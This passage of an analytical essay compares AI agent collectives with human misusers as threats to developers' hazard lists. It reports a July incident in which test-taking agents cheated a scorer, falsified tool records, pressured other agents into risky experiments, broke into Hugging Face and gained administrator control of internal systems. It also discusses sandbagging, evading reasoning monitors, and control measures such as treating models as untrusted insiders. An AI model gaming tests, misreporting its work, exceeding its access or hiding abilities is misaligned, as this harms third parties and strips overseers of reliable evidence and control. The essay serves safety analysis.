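OpenAI compares the agents' conduct with coordinated attacks by human groups. The agents found flaws, increased their privileges and moved from one machine to another. OpenAI says that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", although they make attackers much more capable, and that basic defences remain vital. Anthropic likewise found that GTG-1002 took familiar steps, with a machine doing much of the work.

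The number of agents and their ability to communicate can still change the result. Suppose, using invented figures, that each attempt has a 0.5% chance of finding an unguarded pathway. A person who tries 20 times has about a 10% chance of finding it. If 700 agents try once each, there is a 97% chance that at least one will succeed, and it can then tell the rest. If the agents couldn't communicate, on average only three or four of the 700 would find the pathway.

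These figures assume that the attempts are independent, but they probably wouldn't be, because copies of one model are likely to overlook many of the same things. If 700 attempts were equivalent to only 50 independent ones, the chance of success would fall from 97% to 22%. Human jailbreakers collectively make fewer attempts, but they may differ more in what they think of trying. They can also publish what they find.

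The agents in July divided up the work unusually well. One gave out hundreds of assignments, and others recruited agents for experiments that might ruin their own chances of passing. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. A criminal who tried to recruit 533 strangers would expect many to refuse and some to call the police. People have to persuade one another, whereas a flaw in one model's training can affect every copy. For the same reason, a developer can sometimes correct every copy at once.

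Dishonest employees are a precedent for attacks by a model from inside a company. An engineer at an AI developer may be able to read private code, change a test or copy a model, which an ordinary customer cannot. Companies therefore restrict what each employee can access and record what they do. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommend treating a possibly misaligned model much like an untrusted insider, with access controls, logging and checks for unusual behaviour.

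Shah and colleagues nevertheless put misuse and misalignment in separate categories, because the two call for different remedies. In misuse, the user is the adversary, and the developer tries to keep dangerous capabilities from people who would abuse them. In misalignment, the AI is the adversary, because it knowingly causes harm the developer didn't intend. This distinction doesn't imply that a model searches in a fundamentally different way from a human misuser. By their definition, the Hugging Face attack looks like misalignment. The agents' reasoning shows that they knew they were exceeding their instructions, though they seem to have had no particular wish to hurt Hugging Face.

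Search by a model is harder to separate from human misuse when people direct agents. GTG-1002 chose espionage as its goal and left many of the decisions to a model. OpenAI set the ExploitGym task, and its agents went against their instructions in how they pursued it. In both cases people supplied the original goal and a model did much of the search. OpenAI expects hostile groups to build their own collectives of agents for deliberate attacks. A misuser with such a collective would have most of what made the July agents formidable, though the collective would normally start outside the developer's systems.

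### Harm as a by-product

One argument for a difference in kind is based on the agents' motives. OpenAI calls the attack a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the tests. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He thought it was mapping out what it could do and behaving somewhat cautiously.

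Developers often identify misusers partly by inferring their aims, as when a military institute's involvement drew Anthropic's attention to a virus project. An agent optimizing for a good score has no link to a suspicious institution. Safeguards that depend on detecting a malicious aim may miss an agent that has none.

Safeguards can look for dangerous conduct without knowing the motive behind it. OpenAI applied its ordinary product safeguards to the kind of activity the July agents carried out and found that its classifiers would have flagged high-risk responses on ExploitGym as unsafe. In preliminary experiments, a separate automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested. The July agents escaped these checks because OpenAI hadn't used them in the test, not because the agents lacked malice.

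A developer can also see more of an agent's intentions than of a person's. The agents wrote openly about cheating, and Wijk and colleagues had the raw reasoning from about 1,300 runs. Investigators have no such record of a fraudster's thoughts. But this advantage may disappear as models improve. The second of OpenAI's three tiers for loss of control includes the ability to evade monitoring of written reasoning.

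An agent might still cause a wider range of harms than a misuser. A misuser's aim limits what they try after a request is blocked, and the blocked users in Anthropic's cases all kept to the same kind of activity. An agent with a harmless task could cause any kind of harm that helped it finish. The July agents began by cheating on a test and ended up breaking into a company that wasn't running the test.

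Some kinds of harm are still more likely than others. The agents' main activities all involved computers, and stealing code could plausibly help them understand a test. They had no obvious reason to seek a pathogen and no laboratory to make one in. People also cause harm while pursuing unrelated goals, as the factory owner does. An agent's task may rule out fewer pathways to harm than a misuser's aim does, but it will usually rule out some.

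### What punishment can do

Some hijackers seem to have responded to the risk of arrest, but a model can't go to prison. The prospect of ending its own run may not deter it either. In July, some agents tried experiments that, if unsuccessful, would almost certainly make them fail their tasks. Others looked for agents with little time left and pressed them to take such risks for the group.

This makes a safeguard less useful if it relies on removing whoever fails. In the earlier toy example, an attacker who faced a one-in-five chance of permanently losing access after each failure eventually succeeded about 46% of the time. If five such attackers shared any success, at least one would succeed about 95% of the time, again assuming their attempts were independent.

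Groups of people can accept losses for a common cause too, and some misusers have little punishment to fear. The July agents also cared about one penalty, the failing grade they expected from the scorer. They spent days trying to avoid it by hiding their cheating, but they didn't stop cheating. A fraudster who fears losing an account may do much the same.

A developer has other ways to change a model's behaviour that it can't use on human misusers. OpenAI reported that using its production instructions and supporting software could reduce the models' tendency to compromise computer infrastructure in ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July and moved its saved versions into restricted storage, whereas imprisoning a hacker leaves other people with the same skills free to act.

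These powers help only if the developer notices the problem. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were already using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded some of the behaviour it wanted to prevent. The premise that punishment doesn't deter a model is only partly right, because rewards and penalties do affect models, sometimes in ways their developers don't want.

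### A model that can influence its own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic decide which safeguards a model needs partly from its test results. A capable model might perform badly on purpose or falsify the evidence so that the developer concludes a hazard doesn't apply. The model would then have helped create a gap in the safeguards instead of having to find one. OpenAI anticipated this possibility when it made sandbagging a Research Category.

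The July agents tried hard to manipulate the evidence about themselves. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents in their data were clearly interested in tampering with their records. At least 96 records, about 7%, included false results from a software tool. For example, an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. All the false entries the investigators found were obvious, small-scale trials, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

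OpenAI said that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. This is hard to reconcile with the false entries in the records OpenAI gave the investigators, unless the graders and monitors use different logs. This matters because a developer with reliable logs can discover tampering even when it can't prevent it.

The investigators had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model made mistakes and often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was studying. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies but weren't confident they would have caught them. If developers use models both to take tests and to interpret the results, the same weakness could distort both.

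In July, however, the agents tried to get falsely high scores. A falsely high score for hacking would have made the model look more dangerous, which should lead a cautious developer to add safeguards. A gap would open in the list only if a model hid an ability. Both kinds of deception might use the same methods, but evidence that agents tried to pass a test isn't evidence that they would deliberately fail one. Greenblatt also writes that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, despite their efforts to deceive the automated scorer.

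People can also distort the evidence behind a hazard list. A bug bounty participant could keep the best jailbreak private, and a dishonest employee could change the results. A developer can reduce both risks by consulting other people. It can also have other organisations test a model, compare the results with those of earlier models, or train the model further to reveal an ability it may be hiding. These checks are imperfect, but with them the developer doesn't have to accept the model's first answer.

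Search by a model differs from human misuse because the model is also what the developer needs to measure. If one jailbreaker keeps a discovery secret, another may still find it, but if every copy of a model conceals the same ability, a thousand runs of the test could all produce the same wrong result.

In the toy example, guarding the last of the 100 pathways cuts a well-informed attacker's chance of success from 100% to 5%. If the model can hide its ability to use that pathway, the developer may never guard it, and will then believe the chance is 5% when it is still 100%.

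### Access from inside

A model may also have opportunities that no customer has. On 19 July, after the attack on Hugging Face ended, agents running a different internal model gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's own research systems, helped by material that earlier agents had left behind. A hazard list limited to what customers could do with a released chatbot would omit this pathway.

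The agents worked in parallel for days on OpenAI's systems, with some safeguards switched off. Future models may help write a developer's code, run its tests or train their successors. An agent with such access might weaken a safeguard before any misuser encountered it. OpenAI and Anthropic both list hazards from automated AI research, so developers already know about this general danger, but a list can't cover every action that an internal system might allow.

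Outside access alone can be dangerous. The July agents were outsiders at Hugging Face. Their position inside OpenAI helps explain how they could work together for so long, but a skilled human group or a misuser with enough agents might have caused much of the same damage to Hugging Face. An employee can also abuse internal access without a model's help.

The developer has some advantages when the danger begins inside its own systems. It can stop an evaluation, remove a connection or withhold a tool without subjecting customers to more refusals. OpenAI says its new monitoring is meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of finding concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that nothing is wrong, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. If it works as planned, this would be much quicker than the response in July.

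Even an instant response would leave open the question of what the agents should have access to. Denying access by default is more practical here than in a public chatbot, because the developer knows which tools each test requires. But agents need tools to do useful work, and the July agents showed that a tool can have uses its provider didn't expect.

### Which differences remain

The toy example measured an attacker's strength by the number of attempts, knowledge of the gaps and the number of pathways within reach. Most of the claimed differences between models and people affect at least one of these measures.

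| Claimed difference | Attempts | Knowledge of the list and its gaps | Reachable pathways | Does a difference in kind remain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and many copies | More | Agents can share discoveries | Little direct effect | No |
| Harm as a by-product | Checks that look for malice may stop fewer | No direct effect | The task may rule out fewer harms | Probably not; people also cause unintended harm |
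| No fear of punishment | Failure may not end the search | No direct effect | No direct effect | No; some people accept the risk, and developers can change models |
| Influence over tests | No direct effect | The model may know what the developer doesn't | Some pathways may stay unguarded | Yes, in principle |
| Access inside the developer | Fewer outside limits may apply | The model may learn how safeguards work | More internal pathways | Mostly no; dishonest employees have similar access |

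The July agents looked weakest on knowledge. They had read about the scorer but were wrong about how OpenAI had set it up, so they attacked Hugging Face to get around a check that didn't exist. An optimizer can therefore search persistently and still misunderstand the defence it is trying to beat. Nothing in either report suggests that the agents studied OpenAI's hazard list for omissions.

Differences of degree may be enough to weaken a list substantially. In the toy example, an attacker who could use half the pathways was almost certain to reach a gap, and more attempts and shared discoveries would make such an attacker more dangerous. The human record could therefore underestimate what capable agents will do, even if they search in basically the same way as people.

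Influence over the tests is different because the toy example assumes that the developer's choices determine where the gaps are. If a model can affect those choices by hiding what it can do, its chance of success depends on more than the three measures in the table. A human insider could do something similar by falsifying results, but the developer could have someone else repeat the test. Repeating the test on a deceptive model helps only if the tester can get the model to reveal its ability.

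The 2026 cases don't show a model creating a gap in a hazard list this way. Better evidence would be a model that deliberately scored below a threshold, received weaker safeguards as a result, and later used the ability it had hidden. Developers could look for an early version of this by checking whether models do things in ordinary work that they failed to do in tests. This check would also find unintentional failures, since a model may improve with better tools or more time, so developers would need evidence that the model had failed on purpose.
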